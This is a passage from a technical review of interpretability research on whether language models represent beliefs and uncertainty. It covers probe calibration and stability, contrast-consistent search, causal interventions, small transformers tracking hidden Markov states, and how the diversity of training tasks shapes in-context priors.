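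A change of setting can even alter what a probe tracks. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct, froze it, and applied it after the user's next message. In one set of conversations, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 80 questions wrong both times it was asked, and the probe's reading rose on 79 of them. The reading also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when it switched from right to wrong. Tran concludes that the probe tracked whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. On questions not used to train the probe, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B, had some support in a second model, and did not hold for four others.

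Tran's other measures disagreed with the probe and with each other. As the user kept talking, Qwen's stated confidence fell, while the probability of the tokens in its answer often rose. The probability Qwen gave to "true" when asked to judge its own answer barely changed, except when the user persuaded it to abandon a correct answer.

### Strength and stability

A credence should also affect how a model responds to new information. According to *Are language models rational?*, a belief is harder to give up the closer its credence is to 1. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, found that a probe's probability only partly captures how hard a belief is to give up.

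Researchers trained probes on 12 models to sort statements into true, false and neither, with "neither" covering statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. After calibration, they treated the probability of "true" as the model's support for a statement. They then measured the support for each believed statement P when another statement x came before it, as in "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of the statements x the model doesn't reject for which support for P stays above a threshold. For example, a model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally. If it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

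Support alone explained less than half of the variation in a statement's stability, with a median R-squared between 0.39 and 0.47 across three topics. To test whether the remaining variation mattered, Dies and colleagues paired statements with similar support but different stability, and challenged the model's answer to each one three times. On average, the answer to the less stable statement moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. The effects were small, and the confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36.

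The stability values changed considerably when the researchers estimated conditional support another way, although the two methods' rankings of statements were still positively correlated. The researchers warn that even calibrated probe outputs are estimates of support, not "direct observations of a uniquely defined latent credence". A model may not have a single degree of support for a statement. It could have one when the statement appears alone, another when a user disputes it, and a third when it affects the next word of a story.

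### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection to reading beliefs from probes. Training penalises only the probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe will convert whatever it finds in the model into the probabilities that best fit its labels, whether or not the model has any corresponding belief. The probe may not even be tracking truth. If the true statements in the training set are also the ones that most people believe, or that appear in textbooks, the probe could fit the labels by picking up any of these properties.

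Training without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", on the assumption that a model's beliefs about them should be consistent. If the probe gives the two statements p and q, the loss is

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But the second term also makes the outputs useless as credences. A consistent pair such as 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however unsure the model is.

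Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that for any way of sorting statements into two classes, some probe produces that sorting with zero loss. When they added the word "banana" to half of the pairs and "shed" to the other half, the trained probes often learned to distinguish the two words instead of truth from falsehood.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for calling a model's internal representation a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. A probe trained on labels can establish accuracy, and contrast-consistent search (CCS) aims for coherence, but neither tests use. Researchers test that causally, by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

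Darade and Thorat (2026) ran such a test in *Represented Is Not Computed*, on a transformer whose task has a known solution. The network receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit at position D when N is written in base B. The textbook method is to divide N by B^D, drop the fraction, and take the remainder after dividing by B. For position 1 of 255 in base 16, 255/16 ≈ 15.94, dropping the fraction leaves 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

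A linear probe at the position of the token for D recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R-squared of 0.96, which suggested that the networks used the textbook method. Darade and Thorat tested whether the output used this quotient by replacing what the output positions read from D's position with what they would have read there in a different prompt. Using a prompt with a different N or B never changed the answer, as it should have if the answer depended on the quotient stored there. When only D differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore used the digit position from D's token, not the quotient that the probe had found there.

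Darade and Thorat show that a probe can recover a quantity almost perfectly from a place where the tested route to the output does not use it. The network might still divide N by B^D at the output positions, whose computation they did not work out.

Causal tests answer only part of the philosophical objection. They can show that a model uses a representation, which makes the representation more like a belief than a mere correlate of the labels. But they don't show by themselves that the probe's reading equals the model's credence. If an intervention moves the reading from 0.70 to 0.30 and this makes the model use more masculine language, the representation affects the output, but the model's initial credence could still have been 0.6 or 0.99.

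### Controls for a sound study

A probe can be accurate and well calibrated for the writer's sex even if the model never inferred it. The activations might only preserve the words of the text, and the probe could learn which ones women use more often. To check for this, researchers should first train an equally simple classifier on the words alone. If it does as well as the probe, the model may have done no inference. Darade and Thorat made this kind of comparison by predicting N/B^D from the raw values of N, B and D. The R-squared was 0.50, and the quotient was much easier to predict from the activations.

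An untrained network of the same design is another control. Random weights mix the inputs in so many ways that a probe can find combinations nobody trained the network to compute. In Darade and Thorat's networks, much of the information about the quotient was already decodable before training, and only the improvement over that level can be due to learning. Tran also shuffled the labels as a control. If a probe produces the same pattern after training on shuffled labels, the pattern doesn't depend on the property the labels describe.

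The test data should differ from the training data in ways that matter, because a random split can leave the same words, topics or authors in both sets. Changing the share of women in the test data also helps. By Bayes' rule, if the share falls from 50% to 20% and nothing else changes, the correct log-odds for every text fall by 1.39 (in natural logarithms). If a probe's log-odds are off by about 1.39 on every text, only its prior is wrong. If its errors vary from text to text, it also weights the evidence incorrectly.

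Finally, researchers should intervene on the activations to change the probe's reading, and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same size. This test is most informative when they can calculate how much the belief should change a prediction. For example, suppose a woman would write a certain word next with probability 0.10 and a man with probability 0.02. A model with a credence of 0.70 that the writer is a woman should give the word a probability of 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.076. With a credence of 0.95, it should give 0.096. If moving the probe's reading from 0.70 to 0.95 raises the word's probability from 0.076 to 0.096, the reading matches the credence the model uses for this prediction. If the probability stays at 0.076, the model is basing the prediction on something else.

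## Small transformers trained on data with a known hidden state

Researchers can define a random process with hidden states, generate text from it, and train a small transformer only on that text. Because they know the process, they can calculate the exact posterior over its hidden states at every token, which is what an ideal observer would believe, and compare it with what the network has learned.

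### Hidden Markov models

In the example of sources A and B, the source of a document never changes, but a hidden Markov model can change state as it generates text, so older evidence gradually becomes less informative about the current state.

Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. The hidden state is the place in the cycle. A reader who starts at an unknown place gives each of the three places a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It can't be the fixed 0, so it is either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The fixed 1 is always a 1 and the random bit is a 1 half the time, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/6, which rescale to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The next token is the random bit if the first was the fixed 1, and the fixed 0 if the first was the random bit. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the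 random bit, and the reader knows the place in the cycle from then on.

The same steps work for any hidden Markov model. Let η be the row of current probabilities, and let T^(x) be a table giving, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from one to the other while emitting token x. The updated belief is

η' = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. It is also the probability that the reader gave to token x before seeing it.

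| Text so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The reader gives the next token the same probabilities after "1 0" as after "0 1", but for different reasons. After "1 0", the next token is already fixed, but the reader doesn't know which it is. After "0 1", the reader knows the state exactly, but the next token is random.

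### A fractal in the residual stream

The main experiment in the 2024 paper used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token belonging to its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

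The ideal observer gives state A a probability of 0.85 after a single A and 0.975 after A, A. After A, B it gives state A 0.355 and state B 0.593, and after B, A these two numbers swap, so token counts alone no longer determine the probabilities.

A belief over three states is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete uncertainty. Each new token shrinks and bends the whole triangle of possible beliefs and pulls it towards one corner. This happens at every token, so the set of beliefs that some text can produce is a fractal. It contains three distorted copies of itself, each of which contains three smaller copies, and so on. Such a shape would be unlikely to appear in a neural network by accident.

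Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with a 64-number residual stream on Mess3 text, then fitted a linear map from the final residual stream to the three exact probabilities. The map's outputs closely resembled the fractal when plotted in the triangle. The shape emerged gradually during training, so the network's design probably didn't produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

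However, a network could pass the Mess3 test by storing only its next-token prediction, because for this process the next-token distribution carries exactly the same information as the belief. Plotted in a triangle, the next-token probabilities form the same fractal at 66% of its size.

A second process distinguishes beliefs about the hidden state from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An observer who joins at an unknown point can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Shai and colleagues decoded the network's beliefs from its activations and measured the distance between every pair. Distances between the exact beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the decoded distances, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%, so the network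 kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token.

Shai and colleagues could decode these beliefs only by joining the activations of all the layers. Probing one layer of a larger model may therefore miss a belief that the model holds. A linear probe could miss one too. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without storing its beliefs linearly.

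The original study did not test whether the network uses the decoded beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran that test on the same Mess3 network and found that the answer depends on how one fits the probe. They fitted two linear probes on all 9,840 texts of up to eight tokens, one with ordinary least squares, as in the original study, and one with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They then changed the activations so that the probe read out a chosen belief, and checked whether the network's next-token distribution changed to the one implied by that belief.

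| Probe | Error in decoding the belief | Error in the output after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The probe that decoded the belief about forty times more accurately was nearly useless for changing the output, because it relied heavily on directions in which the activations barely vary and which the network ignores. Along each principal direction of the activations, least squares sets the weight to the covariance with the belief divided by the variance, so a covariance of 0.001 gives a weight of 0.001 if the variance is 1, but 1,000 if the variance is one millionth. The ridge penalty keeps the weight from becoming so large by adding a constant to the denominator.

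So the network does use something very close to the belief, but along different directions from those the most accurate probe finds. Emneby and colleagues intervened right before the output, on a process where the belief and the next-token prediction are interchangeable, so their result doesn't show that the network carries this belief forward and updates it.

### How attention approximates the update

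The ideal observer works through a text one token at a time, and each update depends on the previous one. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, but a transformer can in principle still get the right answer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* gives a construction that combines the updates in pairs, then combines those pairs, and so on, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

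Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found a cheaper solution in transformers with a single layer. Such a layer has two parts. Attention lets each position collect information from earlier positions, and a small network called the MLP then processes each position on its own. In the first layer, attention can only add up contributions from individual tokens, with no access to what the other tokens have already shown. The researchers asked what the best belief of this restricted form would be, and arrived at

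belief ≈ prior + Σ (belief given only this token − prior)

where the sum runs over the tokens so far. Each correction fades with distance, because the hidden state may have changed since the token appeared. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token n places back keeps a fraction (1 − 3x)ⁿ of its influence. The trained networks' attention weights decayed in just this way and hardly depended on which tokens were present.

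The sum goes wrong when tokens agree. In one of their experiments, x was 0.15 and each state emitted its own token with probability 0.6. For a text made up only of A's, the formula and Bayes' rule give state A these probabilities:

| Text | Sum of separate corrections | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A A A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| Very many A's | 0.926 | 0.818 |

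Adding up each token's effect separately makes the belief too extreme. For the clearer tokens of the original Mess3 experiment, the sum after A, A would be 1.29, which is too large to be a probability. The MLP corrects this. Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal that matched the sum between attention and the MLP, and one that closely matched the exact posteriors after the MLP. The match with the sum was best when the tokens were fairly uninformative and gradually worsened as the tokens became clearer.

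The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The process is then less likely to stay in its current state than to move to either one of the others, so a token that favours state A when it appears counts against A one step later, in favour of it again two steps later, and so on. A single head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did worse on such data and represented the beliefs only partly, while those with two heads succeeded, using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

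### Several hidden variables at once

Mess3 has a single latent variable with three values, whereas a real text has many latent variables, including its language, its topic and the age of its writer. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, and a belief over all of them takes 242 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last can be worked out from the rest. If the variables are independent given the text, a separate belief about each variable gives the same information with ten numbers, two per variable.

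Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a transformer learns a separate belief about each of several hidden processes or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3, and merged the outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. Nothing about a token showed that it had five parts. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 that the researchers had calculated for five separate beliefs and far below the 135 for a joint belief. The five beliefs also lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so the network could change one with little effect on the others. Larger networks, with ample room for the joint belief, also learned separate beliefs.

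Separate beliefs about two hidden variables can give the wrong joint probability even when each belief is correct. Suppose there are two hidden bits, and a token reports both correctly half the time and is otherwise one of the four combinations at random. After a report of "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625. The probability that each bit is 1 is 0.75, and multiplying these gives only 0.5625. The product is too low because it ignores that the report was either correct for both bits or random for both.

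Shai and colleagues added noise of this kind to the five processes. At every noise level, the networks settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their predictions worse. Later, they slowly used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, especially when the noise was strong. If large models have the same tendency, one could be well calibrated about a writer's age and country separately but miscalibrated about the combination.

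In these experiments, all the processes run at once, but when a model has to work out who wrote a text, only one of the candidates wrote it. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026), a post on their research group's blog, studies this case using two versions of Mess3 with different settings. A fair coin decides which version generates the whole sequence. Both use the same three tokens, so no single token reveals the source.

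The ideal observer now needs a belief about which version is generating the data and, for each version, a belief about its current state. The joint probability of a version and a state is the version's probability multiplied by the state's probability given that version. For example, if version 1 has a probability of 0.8, and state A has a probability of 0.5 given version 1, their joint probability is 0.4. As evidence for version 1 accumulates, the triangle of beliefs about its states grows, and the triangle for version 2 shrinks towards a point.

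Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on such sequences, each 127 tokens long. On new sequences, a linear map from its activations recovered the full belief with an R-squared of about 0.985. The same test on an untrained network gave 0.45, so an R-squared of that size can mean very little. The belief has five independent numbers and the next-token distribution has only two, so stored predictions for the next token can't explain the trained network's result. This result is the clearest evidence from small networks that next-token training can produce beliefs about both the source of a text and what that source is doing. The researchers also note that the geometry appears most cleanly if the network starts training with small weights.

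### Checking the predictions against exact uncertainty

A high R-squared for a decoded belief is weak evidence that the model's own predictions are calibrated. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests the model's output directly, using "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks with a known posterior and too many possible hidden rules for a network to memorise.

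In the simplest task, a hidden rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the output for each new input. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, all equally likely, so the correct prediction has an entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is) of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules. On new rules, the entropy of a small transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits.

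The harder task used hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols. Every sequence came from a newly drawn model, whose probabilities were listed at the start. The network had to read them and then apply them to the sequence that followed. During training it saw sequences of 20 symbols. The researchers then tested it on longer ones, and repeated the test with a version that had no attention in its last two layers:

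| Length of the sequence | Average entropy error in bits | Error without attention in the last two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Two distributions can have the same entropy but assign different probabilities, such as (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Agarwal and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence from the exact distribution at the training length. It was only 0.00011 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

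They see the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the network learned a general updating procedure, since a procedure memorised for 20 steps should fail abruptly at step 21. That seems right, but the error at length 30 is still more than 150 times the error at length 20. The network without late attention is perhaps the more useful warning, because it shows that calibration on texts like those in training can hide a procedure that breaks down on longer ones. It looked almost perfect at the training length, but at length 50 its error was most of the 2.32 bits between complete certainty and complete ignorance about five options.

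The paper also describes the training target for this task in two ways, once as the next symbol and once as the distribution over hidden states. If training used the hidden states, the network was given more information than a language model gets.

The error also depended on the network's design. In a comparison of networks of roughly similar size, a transformer had an average error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models. Mamba, a newer design that carries a running summary forward instead of looking back with attention, had an error of 0.024. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had an error of 0.411, no better than a network with neither attention nor memory. Yet the LSTM did well on the 20 pairs, and in the study of five parallel processes, LSTMs learned decodable beliefs about all five. The LSTM's high error may therefore come from having to apply a new set of probabilities to each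 sequence.

### Common causes, grammar and poker

In these tasks, the network is trained on the same kind of inference that it is later tested on. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tests whether a network can apply the inference in a setting where it wasn't trained to make it. The data consist of groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a "parent", plus or minus, and the other two show the values of "children", each of which copies the parent's value with a fixed probability. The three settings have copying probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and each uses its own symbols.

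When the parent comes last, the network has to infer it from the children. In the 0.8 setting, each plus child adds 2 bits to the log-odds that the parent is plus, and each minus child subtracts 2 bits. The probability that the parent is plus is therefore 0.8 after one plus child, 0.941 after two, and 0.5 after a plus and a minus. In one setting, the researchers never trained the network to infer the parent from both children. They trained 45 networks this way, each with 4,051 parameters.

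The networks generalised imperfectly. In the setting with the missing practice, their log-odds were right after one child but too low after two that agreed. The researchers traced this to how the networks combine evidence from the two children. Attention averages the children's vectors, so two pluses give the same value as one along the direction that represents the belief. The extra confidence comes from the last step before the output, which divides the whole vector by its size. The vectors of two different children partly cancel, so their average is shorter, and dividing by this smaller size enlarges the belief. In the setting with the missing practice, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others.

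A probe that measured confidence by reading only the belief direction before the final step would identify which value the network favoured, but it would give the same confidence for one piece of evidence as for two.

Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the belief and checked the consequences, a stricter test than most other studies of small networks use. If a network in the 0.8 setting has seen one child and believes the parent is plus with probability 0.8, it should give the other child a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of being plus. If an intervention raises the belief about the parent to 0.9, the probability for the other child should rise to 0.74. The networks' two predictions moved together nearly as this rule requires, most closely in the setting with the strongest copying. Both predictions therefore depended on a single internal quantity, as they should if that quantity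 is a belief about a common cause.

Real sentences have another kind of hidden structure, which is how their words group together. In "I saw him with the binoculars", either person could have the binoculars, and each reading groups the words differently. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) trained transformers to predict the last token of sentences from an artificial grammar. In this grammar, hidden symbols expand into two or three others, over three levels, to form a sentence of up to 27 tokens. The ideal observer for this task uses the inside–outside algorithm, which adds up the probabilities of all possible ways to group the tokens without listing each one.

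The networks' loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate the expected loss at each one. A network that uses only the two previous tokens can't tell whether they belong to a group of two or a group of three, so its loss should be about 1.75 bits. Once it can tell, its loss should fall to 1 bit. The measured losses levelled off near these values before falling further, and at each stage a linear probe began to find the hidden symbol needed for the next improvement. The symbols highest in the grammar became readable around the middle of the network, and later layers used them to refine the prediction.

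Parley scored the probes on how often they named the true symbol, not on how close they came to the exact posterior. In the experiments' grammar, a complete sentence usually allows only one grouping. The study therefore shows more about how a network learns to resolve uncertainty than about how it represents uncertainty that remains.

Poker players can't see most of the relevant cards, so the game is a natural setting for studying a model's beliefs. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands. A linear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe reached about 98%. But the type of hand follows directly from cards in the text, so the model can represent it without inferring anything about hidden cards.

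A two-layer probe's predictions of the chance of winning, which depends on hidden cards, had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, so they accounted for about 35% of the variation in those estimates. The signal was strongest in the earliest layers, where activations are still close to the input, and a nonlinear probe could have done some of the calculation itself. Kamel and colleagues show that the activations contain information about the strength of a hand, but this is much weaker evidence of a belief than the results of studies with an exact posterior.

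### A planted variable in natural-looking text

All these networks learned artificial languages generated entirely by the hidden process. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language by using an existing model to generate the text and adding one hidden variable.

The teacher, which wrote the text, was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions in its activations using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of directions, many of which respond to a recognisable feature of text. As the teacher wrote each token, Jerpelea steered it by adding one of the eight directions to its activations. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed according to a hidden Markov chain. At each token it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one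 of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average.

The resulting text is readable but slightly odd. In one sample, a game "will keep a relaxing feeling with a definite imperative aim". A reader would be unlikely to notice the hidden variable, because each token carries only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about it, or roughly a tenth of a bit, compared with a full bit for one H in the two-source example.

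The design makes an exact posterior possible despite the complexity of the text. Normally a language model reuses stored calculations from earlier tokens, which would carry traces of past steering. Jerpelea had the teacher recalculate them without steering at every token, so that the next token depended only on the visible text and the current direction. An observer with access to the teacher can then run it once with each of the eight directions and use the probabilities it gives the actual next token as likelihoods. The observer adjusts the current belief for a possible step around the ring, multiplies it by these likelihoods, and rescales. The two-source calculation worked the same way, except that here a language model supplies the likelihoods.

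Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, from scratch on 400,000 such documents, about 102 million tokens. The student was given only the text. Jerpelea then fitted a linear probe from its activations to the exact posterior on 4,000 new documents and tested it on another 1,000. The R-squared was 0.49 in the best layer. The probe gave the most weight to the true direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for the exact observer.

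Two more students help explain these figures. One learned from text the teacher wrote without steering. Its R-squared was low, but it still identified the direction more often than chance, presumably because the eight directions correspond to features of ordinary language. The other learned from text with the same eight directions and the same average time between changes, but without the ring, so the direction could change to any of the other seven. On the ring documents, this student reached an R-squared of 0.41 and an accuracy of about 52%.

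Most of what the probe found therefore doesn't require a student to have learned the ring. It can come from learning what text looks like under each direction and applying that to the recent tokens. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to the ring student having learned which direction is likely to come next. The two students' results coincided before the first change of direction in each document, where having learned the ring gives no advantage, which supports this explanation. But the comparison rests on one student of each kind, so it is hard to say how much of the gap could come from chance differences in training.

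An R-squared of 0.49 also leaves about half of the variation in the exact posteriors unexplained. The student may have learned the teacher's behavior under each direction imperfectly from examples, whereas the observer is given that behavior exactly. The student may also apply some of what it learned incorrectly, or store it in a form that no linear probe can read. Neither the R-squared nor the accuracy shows whether the decoded probabilities are calibrated.

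The experiment shows that researchers can compare a network with an exact observer even on text that resembles ordinary language, and that a small transformer can infer a hidden variable that only faintly affects the text. It can't show that large models do the same for natural latent variables. Every document in the experiment had the same hidden variable, and each of its eight values appeared in a vast number of examples. A writer's age or country affects fewer words, overlaps with many other properties, and has no known posterior to check against. Larger models have far more data to learn from, but also far more such variables to track.

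Jerpelea also looked at how the student arranges the eight directions themselves, rather than its beliefs about them. The average activations for the eight directions formed a ring in the right order. But just after a change, the activations still contain traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this could have produced the ring. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the text before the first change. The ring was no longer the most prominent pattern, but a circle in the true order still explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The student had apparently learned which directions follow one another and placed them accordingly, although Jerpelea did not test whether its predictions depend on this arrangement. For the other two students, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

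## How the variety of training tasks decides which prior a model uses

For the small transformers in the last section, the right prior was clear because the researchers tested each network on the process that generated its training data. The choice is harder when a model has seen only a sample of the possible sources. Suppose it has seen sources A and B, which produce H with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. They might be the only two sources that exist, or two draws from a range in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After H, H, T, a reader who assumes only A and B gives another H a probability of 0.629. A reader who assumes the full range adds one to the count of each word and gets (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.600.

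The gap widens if the text comes from a new source. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 words are H. For the reader who assumes only A and B, the log-odds for A are 600 − 400 × 1.585 = −34 bits. This reader is practically certain that the source is B and gives a probability of 0.4 that the next word is H, while the other reader gives 0.6. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, so the difference comes only from their priors.

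### Two Bayesian answers to a regression problem

Much of the research on which prior a network adopts uses in-context linear regression. Each prompt has a hidden weight vector **w**, which is a list of D numbers. The prompt contains pairs of a random vector **x** and a number y, where

y = **w**·**x** + noise

To predict y for a new **x**, the model must infer **w** from the earlier pairs. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used eight dimensions, up to 16 pairs and a noise variance σ² of 0.25. Before training, they drew M weight vectors, or "tasks", from a standard Gaussian. Every training prompt used one of these tasks with fresh **x** values and noise.

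The ideal observer for the training data averages the M tasks, weighted by their posteriors:

**ŵ** = Σᵢ pᵢ **w**ᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − **w**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

A task loses weight when its predictions miss the observed values of y. If new tasks can come from anywhere in the Gaussian, the ideal observer instead uses ridge regression:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

Here the rows of X are the vectors seen so far, **y** lists their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the examples while pulling the weights towards zero, the centre of the prior. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

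A one-dimensional case shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 1.5 and −0.5, the true slope in a new prompt is 0.8, and every example in that prompt is x = 1, y = 0.8.

| Examples seen | Slope from averaging the training tasks | Slope from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

More evidence makes the first observer certain of the wrong slope.

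### A threshold in the number of tasks

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts and varied the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the network performed like the average over training tasks, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression and eventually solved new tasks about as well as possible.

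This is surprising because averaging over the training tasks gives the lowest possible training loss, however many tasks there are. A network that matches ridge regression therefore has a higher training loss than it could. One explanation is that it was trained on too few prompts from each task. With 64 tasks, 128 million prompts provide two million per task, but with 32,768 tasks they provide only about 3,900.

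To test this, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and added more prompts. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to ridge regression when it was above. The threshold was the same whether the extra data came from larger batches or more training steps. For a smaller network, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training four times as long did not change it.

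The network might also have memorised the tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the prior with a Gaussian distribution, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than a predictor using this smoothed prior. They called its behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian", meaning it departs from the ideal observer whose prior is the set of training tasks.

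The threshold grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks at 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ at 32. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) derived a similar pattern for a much simplified transformer. This transformer starts to generalise when the number of tasks passes the number of dimensions, while an observer that averages over training tasks would need exponentially many. The theory explains the proportional growth better than the threshold itself, since it predicts a transition at about eight tasks for eight dimensions.

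### Weighing fit against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation of why a network would adopt a prior that is worse for its training data. They call the observer that averages over the training tasks the memorising predictor, M, and the one that assumes the full distribution the generalising predictor, G. They treat pretraining as a slow Bayesian choice between the two. After N training steps, the log-odds of M against G are

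η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

and the network's prediction is a weighted average:

prediction = σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G, where σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^−η)

ΔL is G's average loss on the training data minus M's. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of each predictor, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data it needs. M needs a table of every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The other three quantities are fitted. γ scales the evidence, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and α makes each further training step count for less.

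Suppose, for illustration, that the complexity term is 6, γΔL is 0.03 and α is 0.5.

| Training steps | Evidence for M | Log-odds of M | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 40,000 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 160,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.998 |

The network first generalises, because G is simpler, and later memorises, because the evidence for M keeps growing. If a larger set of tasks doubled the complexity term to 12, the crossover would come after 160,000 steps instead of 40,000. More tasks also bring M's predictions closer to G's, which shrinks ΔL and delays the crossover further.

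Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression and on two other problems. In one, the network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. In the other, it labels a noisy item, either by recalling the label from training or by copying it from a matching item in the prompt. They varied the number of tasks from 4 to 4,096, the length of the prompts, and the size of the network. For each configuration, they fitted the three parameters on 80% of the combinations of task number and training time and kept the rest for testing.

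The formula predicted the networks' outputs with an average R-squared of 0.97 for regression and a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. Its weight on M correlated at 0.98 or higher with a direct measure of how close each network was to M rather than G. To get this match, the researchers had to multiply the size of G's code by five in three labelling configurations, because the compression estimate had failed. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to M, although the formula predicts that they should continue.

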